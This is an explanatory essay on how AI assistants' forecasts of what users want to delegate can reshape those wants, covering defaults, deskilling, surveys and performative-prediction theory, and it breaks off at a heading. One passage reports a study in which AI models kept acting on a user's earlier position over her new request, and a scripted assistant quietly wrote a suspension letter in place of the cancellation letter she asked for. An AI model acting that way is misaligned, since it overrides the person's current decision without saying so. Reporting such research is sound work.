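# When an AI system's forecast of what you want to delegate changes what you want

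## Delegation defaults and how a forecast can create a want

AI assistants now book travel, edit files, run code and send mail, and each needs a setting for how much it does before a person steps in. A designer can choose one setting for everybody, or have a model forecast from past behaviour how much each person wants to delegate and set the assistant to match. Such a forecast may come true because it described the person well, or because the assistant acted on it. In the second case, the person may have organised their working day around the help, become less able to work without it, or stopped paying attention, and so come to want what the model had predicted. The two cases look much alike in a company's records.

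### Delegation and defaults

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegating to an AI system as transferring to it the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. The recipient is usually an AI agent, a program that takes actions towards a goal instead of only producing text. Unlike a mail filter, which follows fixed rules, an agent works from a loose instruction such as "deal with the easy ones", so the user also hands over some discretion about what counts as easy. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that responsibility and accountability are also part of the transfer, and they want tighter limits on actions that can't be undone. In one of their examples, drafting an email is reversible but sending one to an outsider is not.

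*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a person delegates by taking an AI system's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. Asking for background information does not count. A user who lets an assistant send email transfers authority from the first day, but delegates in this stricter sense only after they stop reading what it sends, and only for messages that matter.

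The delegation default is the amount of work or decision-making that an AI system takes on unless the user says otherwise. Defaults have large effects even where people can easily leave them. *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) reports that about 12 percent of Germans consented to donate their organs, compared with 99.9 percent of Austrians. Austrian law, unlike German law, presumed consent unless a person objected. The two countries may differ in other ways, but the effect also appears in experiments. In one described in *Smart Defaults* (Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, 2009), keeping the default took as many mouse clicks as leaving it, yet 42 percent of participants became donors when they had to opt in and 82 percent when they had to opt out.

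People keep defaults partly because changing a setting takes effort and they put it off. They may also read the default as a recommendation from somebody who knows better, or think of it as already theirs, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

A designer sets a personalized default separately for each user, based on a forecast of that user's choice. Sunstein names two sources for the forecast, the person's own past choices and those of people "like them". Smith and colleagues describe a version they call an adaptive default, which updates as the user makes choices. For example, a car buyer who picks a powerful engine might next find red paint and sporty wheels already selected.

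Sunstein approves of personalized defaults. He compares them with active choice, where there is no default and the user must choose before going on. If the forecast is accurate, the designer trustworthy and opting out possible, he argues, people get almost all the advantages of choosing without spending the time. He concedes in a footnote that they learn less this way. His argument treats a person's taste as something a forecast can get right or wrong. But if the default can change that taste, a forecast that is wrong when the designer acts on it may be right six months later.

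### The email assistant

Suppose a user's email assistant drafts replies when she asks for them, and in one month she receives 100 routine messages, such as meeting confirmations, requests for a document, and notes that need a thank-you. She asks for a draft on 30 of them and sends most of the drafts unchanged. From her record and those of similar users, a model forecasts that she would like the assistant to send replies to routine mail on its own. The company then changes her default so that the assistant replies unless she stops it.

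She no longer opens most routine messages, and over the next month she stops or corrects four replies in 100. The other 96 become new data, and the next forecast gives a higher chance that she wants automatic replies. The company then widens the default to cover scheduling conflicts and simple questions from customers. In a survey, she says she wants to keep the feature. Her past choices shaped the forecast, the forecast led to the default, the default changed her behaviour, and that behaviour supplied the data for another forecast. Theorists call this performative prediction, which means that acting on a prediction changes the outcome.

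Changing the default changed what the data mean. The user previously had to ask for an assisted reply, but now she gets one unless she acts to prevent it. The system records her silence as approval, whether she read the message and liked it or never saw it. Nobody observes what she would have done that month under the old setting.

Comparing her with similar users is of limited help, because if they already have automatic replies, their records reflect the default too. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno raise the same problem for whole populations. AI systems shape what people do, and developers then train later systems on that behavior. Developers can filter machine-written text out of the training data, but that does not recover the choices people would have made without AI.

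Parts of the arrangement already exist. Google describes a Gmail writing tool that draws on a user's past emails, chats and files and imitates the user's style. In August 2026 Anthropic let its assistant Claude send messages from users' Gmail accounts, and TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reports a divided reception. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude asks before it sends anything, except in Auto mode, where an automated check normally replaces the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company had already made Auto mode the default in its programming tool, Claude Code, and by October was preparing to do the same for new sessions in most Claude apps. Google may follow with a more cautious design. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar,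 2026) reports signs of a feature that would wait for confirmation before sending.

In these products, the company, an administrator or the user picks the setting. Forecasting what each user wants to delegate would be a further step, though perhaps a small one. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) point out in *Assistant or Actor?* that a developer could infer what an agent may do from a user's accumulated approvals and interventions.

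### Dependence, deskilling and habituation

Dependence means that giving up the help would be disruptive because work and routines have grown up around it. Suppose the email user has taken on more clients since the assistant began answering her email, and they now expect a reply within minutes. She can still write any one of those replies herself, but not all of them by noon. This doesn't imply compulsion, since people depend on washing machines in the same way.

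The word "dependence" also has a separate clinical meaning of excessive, addiction-like behaviour. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed at least somewhat that they were dependent, but their scores on existing scales did not indicate dependence. When respondents explained dependence in their own words, they talked about chronic use, efficiency and delegation.

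Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided because a person no longer practises it. After a year of automatic replies, the email user tries to write a short message turning away an important client, and finds that it takes her forty minutes and comes out stiff. Many of Milton and colleagues' respondents described a similar feeling and a loss of confidence. These reports of how people feel may overstate the change, because someone who has watched fluent drafts appear in seconds might judge an unchanged ability more harshly.

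Habituation occurs when attention or deliberation fades with repetition, so that approving or delegating becomes automatic. If the assistant still asks before each reply, the user may read every draft in the first week but press "send" without looking by the tenth. The confirmation step then protects her much less than it did at first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

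Taking the assistant away for a day would show whether a user is dependent, deskilled or only habituated. A dependent user would fall behind. A deskilled user would write worse or more slowly, even with a light inbox. A user who was only habituated would cope well enough once she remembered to check her inbox.

Losing skill can also lead people to delegate more, even without a forecast. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), as AI becomes easier to use, people hand over harder tasks, practise less and become less able, so more tasks then seem worth handing over. Each step has some support, but no study has tested the whole sequence by following people over time. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) separates feedback through skill and reliance from feedback through retraining a model. In the email example, the forecast would move the default, the user would write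 less, and her lack of practice would make the next forecast more likely to come true.

### Four explanations of a forecast that came true

The model predicted that the user wanted automatic replies, and now she does, or at least behaves as though she does. Any of four things may have happened.

1. **The want was already there.** She had always disliked routine mail and would have accepted automatic replies whenever somebody offered them.
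2. **She learned that the help is good.** She had doubted that the assistant could get the tone right, saw several hundred decent replies and changed her mind. What she cares about in her correspondence stayed the same.
3. **She left the default alone.** She has no settled view, or would mildly prefer to be asked, and has never opened the settings page.
4. **The default changed the want.** Under the old setting she would have gone on preferring to answer her own mail, even with accurate information about the assistant. Now she is dependent, out of practice or inattentive, and wants to keep it.

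Economists have worked on a closely related problem for decades. A shopper who buys the same brand every week may simply like it, or last week's purchase may have made this week's more likely. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) lists habits, switching costs and learning among the ways one purchase can cause the next. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) calls separating such effects from lasting differences between people a "familiar problem", and traces it to work by the economist James Heckman in 1981. It also warns that an analyst who assumes stable types will mistake other sources of persistence for stable differences between people, which applies directly to forecasts of delegation. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) distinguishes models in which past choices only reveal a hidden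 preference from models in which they also alter how it develops.

When people leave a default alone, a record of their choices can be very misleading about what they want. Smith and colleagues give an anecdote about a large manufacturer that let customers configure their orders on a website and had accidentally preselected the cheapest option at every step. Customers who chose without a default systematically picked more expensive options. A model that learned only from the website's orders would have forecast that customers wanted the cheapest version, and each new batch of orders would have matched the forecast.

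Comparing the email user with a twin whose assistant kept asking first would separate the explanations, provided both are asked to make an active choice. If the user already wanted automatic replies, both will choose them. If she had merely left the default alone, both will give the same answer, which may well be no. If she says yes and her twin says no, she has either learned something or come to want something new. Accurately telling the twin how well the replies turned out would help to decide which. If the twin then says yes, the twin had lacked information. If the twin still says no, that suggests the user's routines, skill or attention have changed. A long free trial would spoil the comparison because it could itself build the habit.

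Real users have no twins to compare them with, and several of the explanations can be true of the same person at once. Learning and a changed want both count as induced preference shifts, which are changes in what a user wants that would not have happened without the system's action. The term describes the cause of a change and does not imply that anything went wrong.

People often lose nothing by delegating more. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who observes that richer people carry less responsibility for their own lives because others have already made many good decisions for them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list gains from AI advice: wider access to expertise, better decisions where people would have decided poorly, and support for those who cannot find or afford a professional. The email user who no longer acknowledges receipts has probably given up very little. If assistants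 improve, people ought to delegate more to them, so a rise in delegation is compatible with all four explanations and doesn't prove any of them.

### Choosing, saying and endorsing

The word "want" is also ambiguous. It can mean what a person chooses, what she says she prefers, or what she endorses on reflection. Choices and stated preferences can differ widely. Smith and colleagues note, for example, that most Americans approve of organ donation in polls, but only a minority agree to donate when an official at a motor vehicle office asks them.

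The third sense draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. His example is Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to follow the sirens and did not want to act on that desire.

Early evidence on delegating email is mostly self-reported. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use an AI agent for five everyday tasks. The students trusted the agent least when the task was emailing a professor (3.10 on a five-point scale), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). They regretted actions the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. The students were newcomers in a single 45-minute session, so their answers describe the start of the loop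 and not what they would say after months of use. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, also found a wish to keep the final say.

The email user could therefore leave automatic replies on, tell a survey that she wants to approve every message, and decide after some thought that she doesn't mind either way, so long as she writes to her oldest clients herself. A model that learns from her settings and clicks is trained to predict only whether she leaves automatic replies on. Her considered view isn't a fixed standard either. If she reflects after a year of automatic replies, her view may be shaped by the routines she has formed, and perhaps by being out of practice at writing.

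## Surveys of what people want to delegate, and attempts to predict it

If using an assistant can change what people want from it, it makes sense to survey them before they have used it much. This is only roughly possible, because most people who can answer questions about AI agents have already used some kind of AI. But people asked about an imagined assistant have not yet organized their work around it.

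### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 people using 45 short scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen scenario from every area. They imagined an AI system that could do the whole task and said how much of the task they would want the system to do, from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (4).

Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had by far the lowest (1.51). The other six areas fell between 1.93 and 2.26. Answers also differed a good deal within areas. In personal finance, for example, 17.0 percent of answers were for handing over everything and 18.7 percent for handing over nothing. A default set near the average would suit neither group, which is a fair argument for personalizing it.

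People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated than people who had not. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of giving a higher answer were 1.42 times as high. The researchers questioned each person only once, so they can't tell whether the AI use or the wish for automation came first. Some people may have tried AI because they already wanted to hand off the task, and others may have wanted to only after trying it. The adjustment holds trust in the AI constant, so the 1.42 excludes any effect that using AI has by making people trust it more.

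The paper's main conclusion is that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final decision. One respondent, for example, wanted an assistant to find an appointment time but "ask for my approval before confirming". The written answers give this conclusion limited support. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0 percent asked the AI to carry out the task, and only 8.8 percent explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person. Many people may have assumed they would have a veto, since the question was about how the AI should do the task, not who should decide. The ratings are better evidence of caution. Only 15.0 percent were for complete automation, and respondents trusted an AI agent working alone less than a human worker or a human-AI team.

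### What software practitioners allow

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and deal with permission requests at work. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost all (98.1 percent) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of permission, and 81.3 percent were more willing when the access had clear limits. Two thirds were less willing when a request didn't fit the task. Majorities would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7 percent), email or other personal information (58.9 percent), or full administrator rights (56.1 percent).

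The answer about email seems inconsistent with the survey of everyday tasks, where communication was the area in which the largest share of people (25.3 percent) wanted the AI to do everything, because an assistant can't take over someone's correspondence without reading it. The practitioners may have been thinking of a coding agent that had no reason to read their email. But the questions also differ in emphasis, since the one about everyday tasks describes getting rid of a chore and the one for practitioners describes giving an agent access. A company could get quite different forecasts for the same person depending on which question it asked.

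The practitioners' accounts of their own attention aren't entirely consistent either. While 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because people may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline. The same caution applies to the 93 percent approval rate they cite for Claude Code. This problem matters most for software that learns from approvals.

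### Predicting a user's answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a predictor of this kind for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. It decides whether an AI agent may pass personal data to another tool, such as a passport number to a booking service. This task is narrower than forecasting how much someone wants to delegate, but the predictor uses both sources that Sunstein named, the person's own past choices and those of similar people.

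The data came from 205 people, who spent about 18 minutes on a website where they "trained" an imaginary future assistant. They read short made-up situations in which the assistant needed certain data to carry out a request. For each item, they could always share it, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need.

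Wu and colleagues then combined two methods. In the first, called in-context learning, they gave a language model the user's age group, education, gender, and attitudes to privacy and AI, along with a list of the user's past decisions. The model used this information to predict the next decision, without retraining, and produced a confidence level for its prediction.

The second method was collaborative filtering, which is also used in many film and shopping recommendations. It gives every user and every request a list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers until combining a user's list with a request's list gives a high score where that user agreed to share. People who made similar decisions end up with similar lists, so one person's answers help predict another's. The researchers kept the most confident predictions, which covered 35.0 percent of requests, and added them to the language model's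 instructions as suggestions.

To test the result, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the questions and predicted the answers from the rest.

| What the predictor had to go on | Accuracy | Share of requests it decided |
|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 66.9% | 100% |
| Decisions on 1 to 4 past queries | 77.7% | 100% |
| Full history (4 to 16 queries) | 85.1% | 100% |
| Full history, deciding only when confident | 94.4% | 25.9% |

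The first few queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. One query often involved several items of data, so this gain took more than a few clicks. The 94.4 percent applies to about a quarter of requests, and the user would still have to decide the rest. When the predictor decided every request, it granted 15.2 percent of those that people had permanently refused.

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were in favour of sharing, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69.3 percent of the time. The predictor with no history was slightly less accurate but more useful, because it identified about 69 percent of refusals and the simple program would have identified none.

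In the test, Wu and colleagues scored only "always" and "never" answers, and they excluded people who had given such answers in fewer than five scenarios, which left 181. Where the data was necessary for the task, participants chose "always" 33.8 percent of the time on average and "never" 10.7 percent. More than half of their answers were some version of "ask me next time". These answers would be the most informative for a forecast of delegation, because they come from people who want to go on deciding, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether the predictor could recognise them.

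### Answers the predictor could not influence

The participants answered without seeing any forecast, and the predictor never granted or refused anything on their behalf. Its score of 85.1 percent therefore measures how well it reproduces choices that people made without it. The score does not show what they would choose after the predictor had been deciding for them for several months.

Suppose the model wrongly forecasts that the email user would always let her clients' booking tools see her calendar. In the test, this counts as an error. In a live product that acts on the forecast, she might come to rely on clients booking meetings directly, and answer "always" when asked again. The same test score is also compatible with the opposite outcome. If a client sees an entry she would rather have kept private, she may withdraw permissions she had been happy to give, and forecasts that were right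 would become wrong.

Wu and colleagues expect accuracy to improve as users "naturally generate more permission history". But when the predictor handles a request by itself, the user doesn't answer it, so her history has the same gap that automatic replies leave.

Wu and colleagues call their predictor a proof of concept. They acknowledge that preferences may change, and want users to be able to correct the predictor's decisions and revoke permissions. A designer could also let users write the permission rules. But users can only correct decisions they notice, and automating permissions is meant to spare them from reviewing most decisions.

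### Stated wants that grow with use

Two small studies followed people through repeated use. For *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) recruited 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science students. For each of seven short videos, participants worked on a question about the order of events and then saw an answer presented as coming from an AI system. They then said whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check, or delegate fully. Checking accounted for 58.7 percent of the 392 choices and full delegation for 12.2 percent.

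The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22 percent with each successive task. If that rate held steady, the odds would be about 3.3 times as high on the seventh task as on the first. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from 2 to 45 percent per task. Trust ratings showed no matching rise, so they don't explain the increase. Participants may have learned the task, grown comfortable with the help or become tired, and Chiatti and colleagues say their design can't separate these causes.

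The choices in this study had no consequences. Picking full delegation handed nothing over and didn't affect the next video, so neither a personalized default nor dependence on work that the AI had taken over can have caused the rise. What people say they want can therefore drift within a single session even when no system acts on it. A study of personalized defaults would have to subtract that drift before attributing any change to the default.

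In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that did respond to its users. Ten people spent an hour on each of two consecutive days using an AI agent to organise a simulated seminar by email. The agent proposed plans, drafted messages, and turned users' corrections into rules and templates for later rounds. Average comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 on a seven-point scale. Comfort with letting it both draft and send them also rose, from about 3 to 4.3, but remained lower. Comfort with letting it send requests for clarification did not change significantly. One participant would want to double-check such messages, explaining that they usually fall outside the plan.

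Much of this growing comfort may have been sensible. The drafts came to match people's style, and participants said they had less to edit. But some were also checking less. One intended to spend less time on individual replies the next day, and another had begun to skim because the agent flagged problems. Comfort ratings could have risen for either reason, and the study had no comparison group using an agent that didn't learn. Long and colleagues also followed two organisers through three real events, but every action still needed the organisers' approval, so the study doesn't show how people feel once an agent has been sending real messages by itself.

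### When past statements outweigh a present request

An assistant may give more weight to what a user said earlier than to what she says she wants now, which makes it harder for her to correct a misreading. Yang (2026) tested this in *When History Overrides Intent*. In one part of the study, six AI models each discussed a personnel decision with a simulated manager for ten rounds. The manager then changed the decision and asked for a message carrying out the new one. The models supplied it in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of 45 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation lowered the rate.

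Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people, using an assistant with scripted replies. Participants first worked with it on a letter in favour of an investment. When another investor pulled out, they chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it didn't point out the difference. Forty-five of the 60 sent it. This group was no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than those who got the letter they had asked for.

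Yang then asked people what they wanted. In the group with the altered letter, 70.0 percent now preferred suspension, as the assistant had assumed, but 43.3 percent had also switched to that preference in the group whose assistant followed their instructions. The altered letter therefore accounts for a difference of about 27 percentage points. Even that may overstate the change in what people wanted, because Yang asked after they had acted, and some may have fitted their answer to the letter they had sent.

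The experiment shows that an assistant that acts on a person's earlier position can change both what the person does and what they then say they want, at least for one decision about a fictional investment. But it used a scripted history within one conversation, so it didn't test memory stored across sessions, and no model forecast how much anyone wanted to delegate.

### Stated wants as a baseline

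A stated want is most useful as a "before" measurement. Before switching on a personalized default, a company could ask the email user how much of her routine mail she would hand over, then ask again in the same words a year later. The default can't have shaped her first answer, and she can say "ask me each time". The company would also need answers from similar users without the default. Otherwise it might think the default caused the kind of drift that Chiatti and colleagues found, or changes of mind like those in Yang's comparison group.

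Her first answer doesn't deserve special authority, though, because she gave it before seeing any drafts. People also make mistakes when they state what they want. In the study by Wu and colleagues, no participant consistently shared only the data that the tasks required, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. A predictor that matched their answers perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

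It is also getting harder to find people to survey who haven't already used AI. More than half of the 289 people in the survey of everyday tasks used language models at least once a day. Their answers could serve as a baseline for the next assistant, but earlier assistants may already have shaped those answers.

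## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

Wu and colleagues scored their predictor on answers it could not influence. Once a company acts on such forecasts, the data it collects next depend partly on the model it chose. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a mathematical framework for this situation. In one example, a bank estimates that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

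The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a person who says "I apologize" performs an act rather than describing one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, lists AI assistants among performative systems, along with election polls, credit scores and traffic estimates. A forecast can also make itself less accurate, as when drivers crowd onto the route an app predicted would be fast.

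### The framework

A model here is a rule that turns what a company knows about a user into a forecast, and θ (theta) stands for the numbers that fix the rule. The distribution map D(θ) describes the data people will generate if the company deploys the model θ. For the email assistant, each data point would pair a user's characteristics with whether she delegated a message. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ, but here it changes with θ. The company usually doesn't know how it changes, and can only deploy a model and observe the data that results.

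A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for using model θ on data point z, often the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ)

Because θ appears in both places, changing the model changes both the forecasts and the behaviour they have to match. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

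By contrast, a model is performatively stable if, once it is deployed, no other model would have a lower loss on the resulting data. A company can check this by retraining on its recent data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, because the company would have to know how each rival model would perform on the data that deploying it would have produced.

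Most companies simply retrain, which means they fit a model to the latest data, deploy it, collect new data and fit it again. If retraining stops changing the model, the model is stable.

### Two kinds of user

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic works for delegation. Let X = +1 for users who lean towards delegating their routine email and X = −1 for users who lean against it. The probability that a user delegates a given message is

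1/2 + μX + εθX

and the model's forecast of that probability is

1/2 + θX.

Here μ is how far users lean one way or the other without any influence, ε is how strongly the forecast affects behaviour, and θ is how far the model's forecasts are from 50 percent. As an invented example, let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. None of the theoretical work discussed here measures ε for delegation.

The model starts at θ = 0, so it forecasts 50 percent for everybody and doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The +1 users delegate 60 percent of the time and the −1 users 40 percent. The company fits a model to these data and gets θ = 0.1. Acting on the new forecasts raises the +1 users' delegation from 60 to 63 percent, so the next round of training gives θ = 0.13, and the one after that gives 0.139. Each change in θ is 30 percent of the one before, and the process settles where the forecast equals the behaviour it produces,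 at θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143.

At this stable point, the model forecasts that +1 users will delegate 64.3 percent of the time, and they do. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen exactly as often as it predicts. But these users delegated only 60 percent of the time before the company acted on any forecast. The other 4.3 points come from the feedback, and comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal them.

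The stable model doesn't have the lowest error, though. With squared error, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. With that model, the company forecasts 75 percent for the +1 users, and only 67.5 percent of their messages end up delegated. The forecast is plainly too high, yet its squared error is smaller than at the stable point.

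A forecast's expected squared error is the sum of two parts. The first is the unpredictability of the user's choice, which equals p(1 − p) for a user who delegates with probability p and is largest when p is 50 percent. The second is the squared difference between the forecast and p.

| Model | +1 forecast | +1 users delegate | −1 users delegate | Unpredictability | Squared gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
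| θ = 0 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| θ = 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 37% | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| θ = 0.143 (stable) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| θ = 0.25 (optimal) | 75% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The optimal model's forecasts fit worse than the stable model's, but they make users easier to predict. The second effect is larger, so the company gets lower error by moving its users further from where they started.

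Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe this as a second way to predict well. A firm with little influence can only learn to forecast better, while a firm with a lot of influence may also gain by steering people towards more profitable behaviour. Ordinary retraining doesn't steer people on purpose, because the company treats the latest data as given at each round. In the example, retraining stops at 64.3 percent, while a company that knew the distribution map and cared only about accuracy would go on to 67.5 percent.

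### Moving apart and moving together

Delegation by the −1 users instead falls from 40 to 35.7 percent, because the model forecasts that they will rarely delegate and the assistant offers them less. If the two types are equally common, the average stays at 50 percent, so the example predicts polarization rather than a general rise in delegation. If 70 percent of users were +1 users, the average would rise from 54 to 55.7 percent, but the −1 users would still delegate less than before.

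Both types delegate more only if the feedback works differently than in the coin example, where a forecast of 50 percent is neutral and anything lower reduces delegation. Suppose instead that any help encourages people to delegate, so that the feedback adds 0.3 times the whole forecast to the original 60 and 40 percent. In Hardt's general formula, if behaviour is a fixed part, which he calls the stable signal, plus β times the forecast, retraining settles at the stable signal divided by 1 − β. With β = 0.3, the two types end up delegating 85.7 and 57.1 percent of the time.

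Both have risen, because even a low forecast leads the assistant to take on some work, and this never makes anybody want less help. One possible reason for this kind of feedback is that people lose skills they don't practice. We need evidence about people to know whether a 40 percent forecast makes them want more help or less, because the mathematics can't show it.

A company's records could also show a one-way rise in how much automation users want when no individual user has changed. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies people who leave a system that predicts them badly. In one example, 70 percent of users belong to a group whose data value is always 1, and 30 percent to a group whose value is always 0. A model fitted to this mix predicts 0.7, which is much closer to the majority's value. Some of the minority leave,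 the majority's share rises to 74 percent, and the next model fits the minority even worse. At the stable point, only the majority is left. Similarly, if people who dislike automatic replies cancel their subscriptions, the average user will seem to want more and more automation.

Users may also differ in how easily a default sways them. Suppose one user would delegate 62 percent of her mail and is unaffected by forecasts, while another would delegate 55 percent but has a feedback strength of 0.7. If we apply Hardt's formula to each user's distance from 50 percent, the first stays at 62 percent and the second settles at 66.7 percent. The model then ranks the second user as more willing to delegate, and a personalized default would give her more automation, even though her higher figure comes from her susceptibility to forecasts rather than a stronger preference for delegating.

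### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the population doesn't respond too strongly. Their condition, ε-sensitivity, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If D(θ) is the data that results from deploying model θ, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between datasets by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other as if each were a pile of earth.

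Their theorem also requires the loss function to be smooth and strongly convex. A smooth loss has a slope that changes by at most β times any change in the data or the model. (This β is unrelated to Hardt's.) A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and has one minimum. Sensitivity limits how far the data shift when the company changes its model, and the conditions on the loss limit how far the best-fitting model shifts in response. Together they guarantee that if two companies start from different models, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the models by at most εβ/γ. When ε is less than γ/β, the gap shrinks towards zero and every starting point leads to the same stable model. In the delegation example β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.3, which matches the shrinking steps above.

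Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can go on forever if any one of these conditions fails. Real delegation defaults may well break the sensitivity condition. Many settings are either on or off, so a company might turn on automatic replies for every user whose forecast is above 50 percent. Nearly identical forecasts of 49 and 51 percent would then lead to very different products. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real case from Wisconsin, where public schools offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and graduation rates jump at the cutoff.

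With a cutoff, retraining may never settle on one forecast. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 when the forecast is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0. Users would behave like this if they all took back control whenever the assistant acted alone and asked for help whenever it didn't.

A cutoff can also leave a company with two stable forecasts. Suppose a user delegates 40 percent of her mail when automatic replies are off and 65 percent when they are on. A forecast of 40 percent keeps the feature off and a forecast of 65 percent turns it on, so either forecast comes true. Two identical users could therefore end up with opposite settings because the company's first guesses about them differed, and each user's record would match the guess.

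Farina and Perdomo found a way to guarantee stability without restricting how people respond. They use a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss over many rounds comes as close as desired to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data collected so far, not just the latest batch, has this property when the loss is strongly convex. If the company picks at random from all the models it has trained along the way, the mixture approaches stability as the number of rounds grows. In the alternating example, training on the whole history brings the forecast close to one half and keeps it there.

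Randomizing among models avoids the need to find a single stable one. Other researchers proved in 2026 that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when feedback is strong, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Farina and Perdomo think their own result helps explain why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback. The result offers users limited reassurance, because a stable mixture leaves the company with no reason to switch to another model but doesn't limit how much people's wants have changed.

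### A stable model can be the worst one

In the delegation example, the stable model is nearly as accurate as the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models must be close together when feedback is weak and the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the stable model can be much less accurate than the optimal one when these conditions don't hold.

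Let the model be a single number θ between −1 and 1, and let the population respond to it by producing the single value z = εθ. The loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

so the model does well when θ has the same sign as z, and pays a penalty for being large. Substituting z = εθ gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Now suppose β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. When the company retrains, it treats the current z as fixed, and the best new θ is 0.75 times the old one. Retraining therefore shrinks θ towards 0, the only stable point. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest, and so worst, at 0. (The loss can be negative, since only comparisons matter.) If the company starts with the best possible model, θ = 1, its risk is −0.25. The risk rises to −0.14 after one round of retraining and −0.08 after two, and it keeps rising towards 0.

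Each round of retraining looks like an improvement to the company at the time, because the new model beats the old one on the data in hand. The new model then changes the data. Miller and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and don't learn whether those ideas make sense outside it. In their example, this happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range where retraining reliably converges. They designed the loss function for the proof, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

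### Calibration is no proof of innocence

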